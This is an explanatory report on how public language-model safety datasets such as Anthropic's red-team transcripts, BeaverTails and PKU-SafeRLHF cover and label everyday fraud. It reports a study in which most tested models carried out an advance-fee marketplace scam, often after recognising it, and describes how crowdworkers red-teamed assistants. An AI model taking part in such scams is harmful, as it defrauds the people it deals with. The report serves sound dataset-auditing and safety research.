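# Everyday Fraud and Deception in Public Datasets for Language Model Safety Training

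## What are public safety datasets, and what counts as everyday fraud?

Public safety datasets are collections of data that anyone can download to train or test how a language model handles harmful requests. They contain requests, model answers and human judgements. A language model is the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. *SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, 2024) identifies 144 such datasets published between June 2018 and December 2024, most of them since the start of 2023. The largest group, 53 datasets, covers several kinds of harm at once. Everyday fraud, the ordinary deception of people for gain or advantage, is one of many topics in datasets of this kind.

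The Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2026), the US consumer protection agency, put reported fraud losses for 2025 at about $16 billion, the highest on record. Imposter scams, in which the fraudster pretends to be someone the victim trusts, accounted for $3.5 billion of those losses and nearly a third of all fraud reports.

Language models differ widely in how often they help with everyday fraud. *I Do Intend to Deliver* (2026) tested whether ten models would run an advance-fee scam on an online marketplace, where the victim pays up front for something that never comes. Each model had 120 conversations. Grok refused every time, Muse took part in the scam in 65 conversations, and the other eight did so in almost all of theirs. Of the 1,004 conversations in which a model took part in the scam, 73% ended in payment.

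Models refuse these requests unevenly, possibly because their training data has few examples of fraud or inconsistent labels for them. Testing this explanation requires knowing how models learn to refuse.

### How a model learns to refuse

Developers first train a model to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. At this stage, the model continues whatever text it is given. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a model that was given the start of a sentence about who was US president in 2006. It supplied the right name, then went on to write about the calendar and an internet gambling law. Given a request for a scam letter, a model at this stage might produce the letter or an argument about such letters, and it would refuse only by chance.

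In the next stage, supervised fine-tuning, developers collect example requests, write or gather a good answer to each, and continue the same next-word training on this much smaller set. As Lambert explains, they usually mask the request so that the model practises producing answers, not predicting what users ask. The request still serves as context. Scam requests therefore teach a model nothing without answers. The model learns to decline if the answers are refusals, and to write scam letters if the answers are competent examples of them.

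In preference training, an annotator, often a paid crowdworker, reads two answers to the same request and picks the better one on a stated measure, such as which would do less harm. The two answers and the annotator's choice form a preference pair, with one answer labeled "chosen" and the other "rejected". Developers use many of these pairs to train a reward model, a second model that reads a request with an answer and returns a single score. Training pushes the chosen answer's score above the rejected answer's and depends only on the difference between them. The language model then writes new answers to a batch of requests, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. Some developers skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the pairs.

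A preference pair records only which of two answers an annotator preferred, which can be a problem when both answers help with fraud. Suppose both contain a working scam letter, but one letter is vaguer. An annotator asked which is less harmful will reasonably choose the vaguer one. The reward model then learns from this pair to score vague scam letters above precise ones, but learns nothing about declining the request.

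Safety training can also make a model less useful, since the easiest way for it to avoid harm is to help nobody. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, met this tension when training models at the AI company Anthropic, and responded by training their preference models on helpfulness as well as harmlessness. Training that leans too far towards caution leads to over-refusal, where the model declines a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. This can easily happen with requests about money, banks and persuasion.

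### Four kinds of data

The term "safety data" covers four kinds of material, and a count of fraud examples means something different in each.

Red-team transcripts record deliberate attempts to make a model produce harmful output so that developers can study the failures or train them away. Ganguli and colleagues asked crowdworkers to hold open-ended conversations with an AI assistant, try to make it behave badly, and rate their own success from 0 to 4. Each transcript shows what an attacker tried and how one particular model responded. It doesn't include a correct answer, so a developer who fine-tuned a model to imitate the successful attacks would train it to repeat the failures that red-teaming is meant to find.

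The same session can also produce preference pairs. At each turn, workers saw two possible replies and picked the more harmful one, and Ganguli and colleagues used these comparisons to train a model that scores harmlessness. They deliberately let each worker decide what "harmful" meant because they considered the concept too complex and subjective to define. Workers probably agree more often on whether a racist tirade is harmful than on whether a slightly embellished restaurant review is.

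Some datasets label each question-answer pair as safe or unsafe, as well as ranking answers against each other. In *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023), crowdworkers checked each pair against 14 categories of harm and marked it "safe" only if it posed no risk in any of them. They then ranked two answers to the same question, once for harmlessness and separately for helpfulness. Both answers can be labelled "unsafe", so the data can show that the answer ranked less harmful is still unsafe, for example when both answers are scam letters. Because the label applies to the question and answer together, a request for a scam letter followed by a firm refusal counts as safe. A count of unsafe fraud pairs will therefore miss some of the fraud requests in the dataset.

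Evaluation prompts are requests that researchers put to a finished model to see how it responds. Researchers usually report a refusal rate, the share of harmful requests that the model declines. Most open safety data is of this type. Röttger and colleagues found that 112 of the 144 datasets were built for evaluation, while only 6 consisted of good example exchanges made for training. Readers can't infer what a model was trained on from an evaluation set. If a popular benchmark contains three fraud prompts, its users learn little about how models handle fraud, but the models may have trained on three thousand fraud examples or on none.

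These kinds of dataset overlap because their builders reuse older data. Of the 59 datasets from 2024 in the same review, 34 took some or all of their entries from older ones. Dai and colleagues likewise drew most of the prompts for their first round of training from earlier open safety datasets. Reuse can carry a gap in an old dataset into a new one. It also means that five datasets with twenty fraud requests each may contain far fewer than a hundred different requests in total.

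### Scams, pretexting and fake reviews

Fraud has no agreed boundary either, but official definitions are a reasonable start. The Federal Reserve's *ScamClassifier model and definitions* defines a scam as the use of deception or manipulation for financial gain. The cross-industry group that wrote the scheme divided scams into nine types, including romance, investment and bank impostor scams, and put lottery and advance-fee scams under business impostors. A letter asking a supposed lottery winner for a fee is one of the clearest cases. The FTC advises consumers that real prizes are free, so a demand for "taxes" or "processing fees" before the winner can collect is enough to identify the scam.

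Pretexting has a narrow legal sense and a wider everyday one. In *The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act*, an FTC web page about the 1999 law, it means using false pretences, including impersonation, to get consumers' personal financial information. The wider sense is more useful for language models and covers posing as someone else, or inventing a situation, to get information, money or access. A phone script for posing as bank staff fits both senses. It also fits the Federal Reserve's definition of a bank impostor scam, in which a scammer gets login details or persuades a customer to move money to "protect" it. An annotator who can give the script only one label must therefore choose between pretexting and bank impostor scam.

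The US rule on consumer reviews, which the FTC's *2025 Fake Review Warning Template* (2025) reproduces in full, covers reviews that materially misrepresent whether the reviewer exists, whether that person used the product, or what their experience was like. Invented customer reviews fall under the rule because the reviewers don't exist. Language models are very good at writing such reviews. The law firm ZwillGen quotes the FTC's warning that AI tools can produce many realistic fakes quickly and cheaply.

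The lottery letter, the bank script and the invented reviews are all dishonest, but the law treats them very differently. Under the U.S. Code, tricking a bank or its customer into giving up customer information can bring five years in prison, or ten in aggravated cases. Fake reviews expose a business to civil penalties of up to $53,088 per violation, but not to prison. The ban on writing them applies to businesses, so it doesn't cover a friend of the owner who praises a meal he never ate, though this is also dishonest. A dataset builder who equates harm with crime will include the bank script but may overlook the friend's review.

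Requests also differ in how openly they state the deception. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of how well models follow their developers' published rules, includes an explicit request for help luring a named marketing manager into entering his details through a fake job application link. Claude 3.7, Gemini 2 and GPT-4.1 all declined, though the evaluation faulted two of the replies for their judgemental tone. This is thin evidence about pretexting in general, because it is only one prompt and its deceptive intent is obvious.

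Other requests look innocent. A bank might want a script in which its fraud team calls a customer, and a web designer might want a dozen short reviews in different voices to fill a mock-up page. A fraudster could use identical wording. Legality can also depend on who is asking, since the U.S. Code exempts a bank that uses false pretences to test its own security. The lottery letter is harder to pass off as innocent because of the fee, although someone teaching a fraud-awareness class could have a good reason to ask for one. Models and annotators that see only the wording have to guess whether a request is innocent.

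### Three ways the data could be at fault

If public data does contribute to uneven refusal, it could do so through thin coverage, inconsistent labels or poor model answers. Each of these problems needs a different fix.

Coverage means how many distinct examples of a type of request a dataset holds, and how varied they are. A hundred rewordings of the lottery letter add very little coverage. A model trained on them might reliably refuse to write the letter but still write the invented reviews, and collecting more kinds of fraud would fix this. A small number of examples isn't necessarily a problem. Lambert notes that a few thousand can change a model's behaviour substantially, even though a full fine-tuning set may contain about a million prompts. Whether a few dozen fraud requests are too few depends on how much a model that learns to refuse other harmful requests also learns to refuse fraud.

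Labels are inconsistent when a dataset contains the relevant examples but annotators have judged similar ones differently. One annotator files the bank script under fraud, another files it under privacy, and a third marks it safe because it is polite and asks for nothing violent. Disagreement over category mostly makes counts of fraud in the dataset unreliable. Disagreement over safety is worse because it trains a model on contradictory labels for the same request, and collecting more data under the same instructions would add more of them.

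A dataset with wide coverage and correct labels can still do damage if its example answers are poor. In a preference pair, the chosen answer may be the vaguer of two scam letters, or a refusal so broad that it teaches the model to avoid the subject of banks altogether. In *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues audited Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, a widely used source of such pairs, because they thought the quality of this feedback and its effectiveness as a safety measure remained unclear. Adding more fraud requests to the dataset would not resolve those doubts.

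Some uneven refusal may have little to do with public datasets. In the marketplace test, the model playing the seller had recognised the scam in 133 of the 737 conversations that ended in payment. For Anthropic's Sonnet, it was 65 of 78. Those models did not need more examples to recognise a scam, although they may have needed more examples of refusing to run one. Companies also use their own data. Röttger and colleagues found that 16 of 29 leading model releases reported safety tests, and 11 of those 16 used undisclosed proprietary data. That finding concerns testing, but a company that keeps its test prompts private is unlikely to publish all its training examples. Public datasets can explain how Grok or Sonnet behaves only to the extent that their developers trained them on those datasets or similar data.

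## How does Anthropic's red-team data record fraud and deception?

Anthropic used its red-team data to build the model that scored its assistants' answers for harmlessness, and Meta used the data in the safety training of Llama 2-Chat (Harandizadeh, Salinas and Morstatter, 2024, *Risk and Response in Large Language Models*). The data has a "Fraud & deception" label, but reviewers labeled only a sample of about 1,000 of the 38,961 transcripts by topic, so finding scams in the rest requires another method.

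### Who chose the topics

Ganguli and colleagues collected the transcripts between November 2021 and June 2022. They hired 324 crowdworkers in the United States, 307 through Amazon's Mechanical Turk and 17 through the freelance marketplace Upwork, to get an AI assistant to say "obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things" in open-ended conversations. Most conversations lasted one to four turns. The researchers asked the workers to be creative, keep to one topic per conversation and avoid obvious profanity, and gave them a short list of example topics. Workers chose their own topics, could avoid any they found upsetting, and weren't told what counted as harmful.

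The transcripts therefore show what paid workers thought of when asked to make a chatbot misbehave. A racist joke comes to mind more easily than a lottery scam letter, because a good scam letter is polite and a model that writes one is being helpful, not obnoxious. A worker might never think of fake restaurant reviews. If so, the number of fraud attacks reflects how readily people associate fraud with a badly behaved chatbot, and it could be low even though fraud is very common in real life.

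Ganguli and colleagues noticed a similar gap. Their models had trained partly on computer code, yet they saw no attacks that asked for malicious programs. They could have mentioned such attacks in the instructions but chose to be less prescriptive to encourage creativity. They suggest that future projects might combine free choice with a list of harms for workers to target. Including fraud on such a list would have ensured that the data contained at least some scams.

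A small group of about 50 workers also produced roughly 80% of the attacks. If two or three of them liked inventing scams, the dataset could hold hundreds of fraud attacks based on only their ideas, but it could hold very few if none of them did. The released file gives each worker an anonymous number, so a researcher who found the fraud attacks could check how many people wrote them.

Workers on Mechanical Turk earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for each set of five conversations, however long the set took, which rewarded speed and made repetition more likely. Some reused a template, asking for an insulting term for one group after another and changing the letter it had to start with each time. Harandizadeh and colleagues later found 172 transcripts on offensive terms that start with a given letter. Workers could do the same with fraud by asking for a scam email and then swapping in the name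 of a different bank. A raw count of fraud attacks could therefore easily overstate the variety of fraud in the data.

### How reviewers tagged a small sample

Reviewers added the topic tags after the attacks were complete. Ganguli and colleagues drew 1,000 transcripts at random, 500 from each of two models. One was a "prompted" model, which was given 14 example conversations showing helpful, honest and harmless behaviour. The other was trained with reinforcement learning against a reward model. Three reviewers from Upwork read each transcript. Each reviewer rated how well the attack had worked and picked up to two tags from a list of 20, so one transcript could have up to six.

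The sample is about 3% of the dataset, and the released file may contain fewer tagged transcripts. Harandizadeh and colleagues found tags on only 742 transcripts, or 1.9%.

The tagged sample also doesn't represent the whole dataset. The workers attacked four types of model in three sizes each, but the sample covers only the largest version of two types. It includes 500 transcripts from each of those two models, although the prompted model received 17,739 attacks and the one trained by reinforcement learning received 3,081. An attack on the second model was therefore almost six times as likely to enter the sample. Even if the number of fraud tags were exact, multiplying it by 39 wouldn't give a reliable estimate for all 38,961 transcripts.

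The released file includes the short description of the plan that the worker wrote before each attack, and these descriptions are a better starting point for a search. Searching them for words such as "scam" or "fake" would find some untagged fraud but miss any plan the worker described in other terms.

### Two tags for dishonesty

Ai2's *Risks & Harms Taxonomy Resources for Foundation Models*, a catalogue from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research institute, reproduces all 20 tags. "Fraud & deception" and "Non-violent unethical behavior (e.g. lying, cheating)" are separate entries. The others, in the catalogue's order, are as follows:

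- **Before "Fraud & deception":** discrimination and injustice; hate speech and offensive language; violence and incitement; bullying and harassment; "Other"; theft; invalid attempts; soliciting personally identifiable information; conspiracy theories and misinformation; substance abuse and banned substances.
- **After it:** weapons; adult content; property crime and vandalism; animal abuse; terrorism and organised crime; sexual exploitation and human trafficking; self-harm; child abuse.

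This order probably runs from the most to the least common tag. Ganguli and colleagues report the first five entries, including non-violent unethical behaviour in fourth place, as the most frequent, and they give the last five as examples of less common tags. If so, "Fraud & deception" ranks twelfth of 20, or tenth without "Other" and invalid attempts. This inferred rank doesn't show how many transcripts involve fraud or how many of those attacks succeeded. Readers can get an exact count from the tagged transcripts in the released file.

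The two tags overlap a good deal. Most reviewers would presumably tag the lottery letter as fraud. Invented customer reviews are both deceptive and a form of lying, so a reviewer could reasonably choose either tag or both. A script for posing as bank staff could also be tagged as soliciting personal information. Counting only "Fraud & deception" would miss some everyday fraud, but adding every transcript tagged as unethical would include much that is unrelated to fraud.

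Selecting transcripts by the tag for non-violent unethical behaviour would also include other material, such as pranks. Harandizadeh and colleagues used a computer to sort the whole dataset into topics, then matched each topic to an existing tag where they could. They matched only one topic to this tag, and it consisted of 313 transcripts about pranks.

Among the five most common tags in the tagging exercise, attacks tagged as non-violent unethical behaviour succeeded relatively often. Ganguli and colleagues think this may be because such attacks are subtler than the rest. The result would fit the idea that models trained to avoid hateful language are easier to prompt into dishonesty. But the tag covers pranks and cheating as well as lies told for money, so the result can't show that the models were especially likely to help with scams.

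Later users of the data can blur the categories further. Harandizadeh and colleagues mapped the tags to the categories of another safety dataset, Do-Not-Answer, and changed "Fraud & deception" to "Financial Crimes". The original tag might have been applied to a conversation in which a worker tricked the assistant into writing a false excuse for an employer, which is not a financial crime.

### What the agreement figures measure

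Ganguli and colleagues used Fleiss's kappa to measure how closely the three reviewers and the worker who had carried out the attack agreed on whether it had succeeded. Kappa is 1 when raters always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as they would by chance. On the full scale from 0 to 4, kappa was 0.32. It rose to 0.49 when they grouped the ratings into success (3 or 4) and failure (0 to 2), and to 0.55 when they also left out the original worker. They describe this as poor to fair agreement.

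Fraud may be harder to judge than most topics. If a model writes a clumsy scam letter, one reviewer may call the attack a success because the model complied, while another may call it a failure because the letter would fool nobody. Ganguli and colleagues worried about judging responses to requests for bomb-making instructions, which are hard to assess without specialist knowledge, because they didn't know their workers' expertise. Likewise, someone who has never worked in a bank may not be able to tell whether a bank impostor's script would work on a customer.

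None of these figures measures whether reviewers agreed on the tags. Three reviewers could all rate an attack as a complete success while one tagged it as fraud, another as lying and the third as theft. Anthropic describes the tags in the released file as one list of up to six per transcript and does not mention which reviewer gave which tag, so agreement would be difficult to calculate from the file.

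Harandizadeh and colleagues partly checked the tags by comparing the first tag on each tagged transcript with the topic their software had assigned, after grouping both into five broad kinds of risk. Agreement was substantial for three of the five, including "Malicious Uses", which is reassuring about the broad groups. But both dishonesty tags fall under "Malicious Uses", along with drugs, weapons and violence, so the score would be no lower even if reviewers had always confused fraud with lying.

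The file also includes a harmlessness score from Anthropic's reward model for every transcript, tagged or not. Among attacks that workers rated as fully successful, Harandizadeh and colleagues found that the model scored requests for private information as less harmful than malicious uses or hateful content. One possible reason is that the assistant made up some of the addresses it gave out, and an invented address does little damage. The finding is somewhat relevant to pretexting, which often seeks private information. The comparison has no separate score for fraud, which is again included in "Malicious Uses".

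### Why no cluster is called fraud

With so few tags, several researchers have instead grouped the attacks by their wording. The 2024 audit of Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset by Chehbouni and colleagues grouped the workers' prompts using a method called K-means. Software first turns each prompt into a list of numbers, so that prompts with similar meanings end up close together. The researcher chooses the number of groups, and the algorithm places that many centres among the prompts. It assigns every prompt to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the middle of its group, and repeats both steps until the groups barely change. A person then reads some prompts from each group and names the group.

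Chehbouni and colleagues named their ten clusters racist language, theft, other illegal activities, harmful pranks, offensive language, sexual content, privacy, violence, drugs and irrelevant. None is called fraud, but their examples of other illegal activities include a question about how to embezzle money and a request for help making a fake vaccine card.

K-means assigns every prompt to a group, and ten groups is very few for a collection with about 42,000 preference pairs. A few hundred scam requests would probably not form their own group. They would join whichever larger group they most resembled, much as the embezzlement question is grouped with one about where to get an unmarked gun. A bank impostor's script might be grouped under privacy because it mentions account details. A request for a dozen cheerful restaurant reviews contains no criminal vocabulary and could be classed as irrelevant.

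The software that Harandizadeh and colleagues used, by contrast, can leave out a transcript that fits no topic. It found 38 topics in the full set of transcripts. The second largest, with 3,135 transcripts, was about stealing, especially cars. Another 1,713 transcripts contained requests for personal details such as home addresses, and 626 were about hacking, a topic they matched to the label "identity theft". They matched no topic to "Fraud & deception". But 11,365 transcripts, or 29% of the total, fitted no topic, and the settings required at least 150 similar transcripts to form one, so a set of 149 nearly identical lottery letters would not have appeared in the results.

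Varied fraud would be even harder to detect by clustering. Lottery letters, bank scripts and fake reviews share few words, so 300 transcripts spread evenly across them might not form a topic, while 300 copies of one scam email probably would.

Ganguli and colleagues also mapped the attacks and labelled the clusters by hand. The labels in their short memo of September 2022 include "theft", "identity theft", "piracy" and "cheating", but again not fraud. Their cluster of requests for personal information held 916 attacks, a little over half the number that Harandizadeh and colleagues later assigned to a similar topic. Since the two analyses of the same dataset differ this much on a shared topic, neither is a good guide to the size of a topic absent from both, such as fraud.

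Still, three attempts to sort the data by topic produced no fraud cluster, which is some evidence against a large number of scam requests. If there were several thousand, as there are for theft, at least one analysis would probably have picked them out, but a few hundred could easily have gone unnoticed. The fraud tag also probably ranks some way below theft, which suggests that fraud is present but not a major theme.

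The released data may be missing some fraud. To protect privacy, Ganguli and colleagues ran a filter for details such as phone numbers and street addresses and removed what it caught. Realistic scams often contain such details. The filter could have caught a fake prize letter with a number to call but would have let a vague one through.

### From transcripts to preference pairs

Developers who train on "the Anthropic data" may be using either of two datasets that share a download page. The red-team transcripts are whole conversations with ratings and scores, and a few also have tags. The HH harmlessness pairs are the preference pairs about harm in the Helpful and Harmless dataset.

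Both came from the same kind of session, in which workers picked the more harmful of two replies at every turn. The other reply became the chosen answer, however bad it was. One conversation about a lottery scam could therefore produce several pairs, which would make the dataset larger without adding another scam.

The two datasets don't cover the same models. According to Anthropic, the harmlessness pairs come only from its base models, which it defines as 52-billion-parameter models trained to behave as if they had read the example conversations. Ganguli and colleagues collected so many attacks on the prompted model because they needed comparisons for training. Attacks on the models with stronger safety training appear in the transcripts but not in the pairs. Half of the tagged sample comes from one of those models, so some of the few fraud tags describe attacks that a developer training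 on the pairs would never use.

The pairs also have no topic tags, so a developer has to search the text to find the fraud examples before counting them or checking whether the chosen answers refuse.

BeaverTails later drew on Anthropic's 2022 red-team data, and HELM Safety, a Stanford leaderboard that compares models on safety tests, uses it as a fixed set of prompts. *Anthropic Red Team*, Stanford AIMS Lab's page on this test, lists 995 items and marks the test as saturated, meaning that current models score too well for it to distinguish between them. Those high scores are weak evidence about how models handle scams, because the prompts come from conversations in which workers chose their own topics.

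## How do BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF classify and sample fraud?

BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF are two large public safety datasets from Peking University. Their annotators gave at least one harm category to every answer they judged unsafe, whereas Anthropic's reviewers tagged only a small sample of transcripts by topic. Neither dataset has a category for fraud alone. BeaverTails groups fraud with theft and hacking, while PKU-SafeRLHF divides it among at least four categories.

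### Questions from older datasets

*BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) started with more than 28,000 prompts from two earlier collections: Anthropic's red-team data and Safety-Prompts, which a different group had built to assess Chinese language models. Both contain conversations, so the researchers kept only each conversation's first question and added some context when the question seemed too short or incomplete.

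BeaverTails therefore covers much the same topics as its sources. If Anthropic's crowdworkers rarely thought of scams, few scams could reach BeaverTails from their transcripts. Keeping only the first question may also have removed some fraud. If a worker asked for help with a letter and explained only in the second message that it was a scam, BeaverTails would contain just the first request. Pretexting is especially likely to be lost because it often relies on a false situation built up over several messages. The prompts average fewer than 14 words, which is enough to ask how to impersonate a bank but leaves little room for a cover story.

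Ji and colleagues generated new answers by running each question through Alpaca-7B, a small open model, several times, with settings that made the answers vary. Alpaca-7B had weak safety training and often complied with harmful requests, so the dataset has many unsafe answers to label.

### About 20 labels for every question

BeaverTails contains 333,963 labelled question-answer pairs but only 16,851 distinct prompts. Alpaca-7B generated about six answers to each prompt, which produced 99,734 distinct pairs. An average of 3.34 crowdworkers labelled each pair, and the 333,963 total counts every worker's label separately. A question about running a lottery scam would therefore appear about 20 times.

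Seeing several answers to the same question helps a model learn what makes an answer safe or unsafe, and having several people judge the same answer shows how often they disagree. Ji and colleagues report that the crowdworkers agreed 81.68% of the time on whether a question-answer pair was safe.

The smaller release, BeaverTails-30k, repeats its prompts much less. It has 30,207 pairs from 7,774 prompts, and one crowdworker labelled each pair. The full version has 11 times as many labelled pairs but only about 2.2 times as many prompts.

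### How BeaverTails separates crime from lying

Annotators checked every pair against 14 harm categories and could assign more than one. *SafeSteer* (2025), a study of ways to steer models towards safe answers, gives the number of labels in each category. The percentages below are out of the roughly 185,000 pairs labelled unsafe.

| BeaverTails category | Labelled pairs | Share of unsafe pairs |
|---|---|---|
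| Violence, Aiding and Abetting, Incitement | 88,589 | 47.9% |
| Non-Violent Unethical Behavior | 66,721 | 36.1% |
| Financial Crime, Property Crime, Theft | 32,159 | 17.4% |
| Hate Speech, Offensive Language | 30,100 | 16.3% |
| Discrimination, Stereotype, Injustice | 26,778 | 14.5% |
| Drug Abuse, Weapons, Banned Substance | 18,577 | 10.0% |
| Privacy Violation | 16,517 | 8.9% |
| Controversial Topics, Politics | 10,214 | 5.5% |
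| Sexually Explicit, Adult Content | 7,617 | 4.1% |
| Misinformation about ethics, laws and safety | 4,243 | 2.3% |
| Animal Abuse | 3,920 | 2.1% |
| Terrorism, Organized Crime | 2,735 | 1.5% |
| Self-Harm | 2,256 | 1.2% |
| Child Abuse | 1,840 | 1.0% |

The shares add up to well over 100% because the average unsafe pair has about 1.7 categories.

Criminal fraud falls under the category "Financial Crime, Property Crime, Theft". The formal definition covers illegal activities that lead to financial loss, with fraud as the first example. The working guidance for annotators is much looser, listing fraud and pyramid schemes alongside hacking, pickpocketing, tax evasion, copyright issues and stealing a neighbour's dog. Theft probably makes up a large part of this category, since stealing was the second-largest topic that Harandizadeh and colleagues found in Anthropic's transcripts.

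Deception that breaks no law belongs in "Non-Violent Unethical Behavior". The definition gives lying, cheating, deceiving and betraying trust as examples. The annotator guidance also lists teaching people to swear, bullying, nuisance calls, plagiarism, leaking secrets and artificially raising prices. One entry is deceiving parents and relatives "in non-illegal ways", so legality separates the two categories. Annotators had to judge legality from very short questions, and the guidance doesn't specify which country's law to use.

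Fraud can also fall under categories whose names don't suggest it. The guidance for the violence category includes "teaching criminal methods", so an answer that explains how to run a scam could count as violence. Ji and colleagues noticed that annotators often chose both violence and non-violent unethical behaviour for the same pair. They explain that the violence category also covers detailed instructions for crimes that need no physical force. Some of the 88,589 pairs in the violence category, the largest in the dataset, may therefore be about fraud.

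Pretexting might come under "Privacy Violation", where the guidance is unusually strict. A model must refuse to give out personal details even to someone asking about a relative, because it can't verify who the user's family members are. This rule is sensible for pretexting, since the caller is often lying about the relationship. The misinformation category is much less useful for everyday fraud. Annotators judged factual accuracy only where it affected personal safety, law or morality, and the guidance includes a completely wrong account of a historical event as an example of a safe response. A false claim about how well a vacuum cleaner works would usually fall outside this category.

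The 17.4% share could therefore overstate or understate the amount of fraud, because it includes car theft but leaves out scams that annotators filed under other categories and fraud requests that Alpaca-7B safely declined. At 20 labels per prompt, the 32,159 labels would come from about 1,600 questions about all financial and property crime if every answer received the label, and from more if only some did.

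### What a broad category does to the labels

A category that covers both minor rudeness and serious deception is harder to apply. *ToVo* (2024), which builds safety labels by having several models vote, tested its own models on BeaverTails and had difficulty with questions about how to prank someone. The annotators had put most of these questions under non-violent unethical behaviour. The models tended to flag the pranks as potentially unsafe, but without details of the prank it was hard to tell whether they were unsafe under the BeaverTails definitions. Lies pose the same problem, because a request for help telling "a convincing lie" could concern a surprise party or an insurance claim.

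Classifiers are also less accurate on this category. *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (2025) reports accuracy on BeaverTails of roughly 85% to 93% for financial crime and 80% to 88% for unethical behaviour, depending on the classifier's settings. Under the same settings, accuracy was always higher for financial crime. This is consistent with unethical behaviour having a vaguer definition, though its questions could simply be harder.

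Detecting offensive language cannot replace labelling harm by category. Ji and colleagues tested Google's Perspective API, which scores text for toxicity, on answers from two Alpaca models. The API consistently gave low harm scores to answers about non-violent unethical behaviour that human annotators, GPT-4 and the researchers' own classifier all rated as harmful. Ji and colleagues attribute these errors to the API's reliance on keywords and poor handling of context. It would probably also give a low harm score to a politely worded scam letter.

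The BeaverTails team designed its 14 categories to help annotators judge safety, not to count fraud. At first, annotators judged safety and ranked the answers in a single step, and they disagreed with the researchers so often that the team rejected every batch for two weeks. The researchers then had annotators check each question-answer pair against the categories before ranking the answers, and agreement rose by about 15%. It makes little difference to the safety judgment whether an annotator files a scam under financial crime or unethical behaviour, since either choice makes the pair unsafe.

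It matters more to anyone who selects data by category. Ji and colleagues spread the 140 prompts in their own safety test evenly over the 14 categories, so the single category for financial crime, property crime and theft got ten. A test like this could easily include no scams.

### How PKU-SafeRLHF generated its prompts

*PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) relied much less on crowdworkers' ideas. Language models wrote 77.6% of its 44,600 prompts, with Alpaca3-70B writing 63.6% and WizardLM-30B-Uncensored 14.0%. At least some of the other prompts came from BeaverTails, so a question from an Anthropic crowdworker could have passed through two datasets to reach this one.

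For each of 19 harm categories, the researchers wrote many example questions by hand, selected 30 that covered three levels of severity, and drafted a set of safety guidelines. They gave a model the examples, guidelines and severity rules, and asked it for three new questions that would violate the guidelines, in order from minor to severe harm. Finally, Alpaca3-70B generated a possible reason for asking each question and added it as background in the user's voice. In one example from its instructions, a question about secretly dumping industrial wastewater gains a sentence about the factory's high treatment costs.

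This method resembles the list of target harms that Ganguli and colleagues had suggested. It guarantees some coverage of economic crime as a category, but not of any particular crime within it. If most of the 30 examples for economic crime were about tax evasion and money laundering, the models would probably have written more questions about those crimes and few or none about scams.

The models produced about 34,600 prompts from 570 examples, 30 for each of 19 categories. Ji and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how much a model's wording varies, to 0.2 for this step, compared with 1.5 when models wrote the answers. A low temperature favours the most predictable wording, so some of the roughly 60 prompts per example are likely to resemble each other closely.

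PKU-SafeRLHF's prompts appear more varied overall than those in BeaverTails. When the researchers mapped equal numbers of prompts from both datasets by meaning, those from PKU-SafeRLHF were more spread out. But the map covers all topics at once, so new categories such as environmental damage and national security would widen the spread even if PKU-SafeRLHF contained no more kinds of scam than BeaverTails.

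### Fraud in four categories

Four of the 19 categories are especially relevant to fraud. The table quotes part of each definition and summarises the examples of minor and moderate harm.

| Category | Definition | Minor harm | Moderate harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic Crime | "Illegal acts committed by individuals or groups to obtain economic or professional benefits" | Leaving a restaurant without paying | False investment schemes that cause large losses |
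| Cybercrime | "Using the internet to commit fraud, identity theft, data breaches" | Stealing someone's information; minor online extortion | Hacking a small business's servers |
| Mental Manipulation | "Deliberately and covertly using deceptive or exploitative strategies" | Misleading one person or a small group | Organised brainwashing on social media |
| White-Collar Crime | "Abusing professional power for personal gain" | Late work by a negligent official | Embezzlement or bribery involving significant sums |

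The full definition of Economic Crime includes consumer fraud, and the full definition of Cybercrime includes scams, so an online shopping scam fits both. It arguably also fits Mental Manipulation, since the seller covertly uses deception to influence a buyer's decision for the seller's benefit. White-Collar Crime could also apply if the seller is an employee abusing a position at a real shop.

In practice, annotators don't seem to have used these labels together very often. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong et al., 2025), the conference version of the paper, reports the correlation between each pair of categories. A correlation of 1 means that two labels always appear together, 0 means that the presence of one doesn't help predict the other, and a negative number means that they tend to appear apart. The correlation is 0.55 for Economic Crime and White-Collar Crime, the highest for any pair, but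 only 0.03 for Economic Crime and Cybercrime and −0.28 for Economic Crime and Mental Manipulation.

Ji and colleagues take the mostly low correlations as a sign that the categories separate harms well, but for fraud they could also result from how the dataset was built and labelled. Each model-written prompt began as an example of a single category, which would make any two labels less likely to appear together. The dataset may also contain few online scams compared with hacking and other crimes, or annotators may have chosen one label when two or three would have fitted. It isn't possible to tell from the correlations alone which explanation is right.

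GPT-4's role in the labelling could have added to the confusion. It recommended labels for each pair, and annotators considered its analysis before deciding for themselves. But Ji and colleagues gave GPT-4 a shorter set of definitions than the annotators had. Its definition of Cybercrime covers attacks on networks and computer systems, with no mention of fraud or scams, so GPT-4 could have left that label off a phishing email that fitted the annotators' definition.

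Searching the released data for Economic Crime can miss questions about phishing. One question asks how to build a fake website that collects people's personal information. Annotators marked both answers as privacy violations and neither as an economic crime, which may be correct, since stolen information isn't always used to steal money. Pretexting can be even harder to find. In an example from the paper, an answer suggests pretexting as a way to get into a government database, and the labels are Cybercrime and Endangering National Security.

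### Where ordinary lying goes

In BeaverTails, a lie that breaks no law clearly fits under unethical behaviour, a category that also covers many other things. PKU-SafeRLHF has no such category, and its nearest substitute is Mental Manipulation. A false excuse to an employer could qualify, because it uses deception to influence someone's decision to the liar's advantage. But an annotator who looked at the examples might hesitate, since the more serious ones are about brainwashing and ideological control, which have little to do with pretending to be ill to miss work.

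Such a lie might also receive no category, and an answer that fits none of the 19 categories counts as safe by default. If annotators decided that a dishonest but legal request was neither manipulation nor crime, an answer containing the lie would count as safe. A developer training on the data would then have no reason to teach the model not to write such lies.

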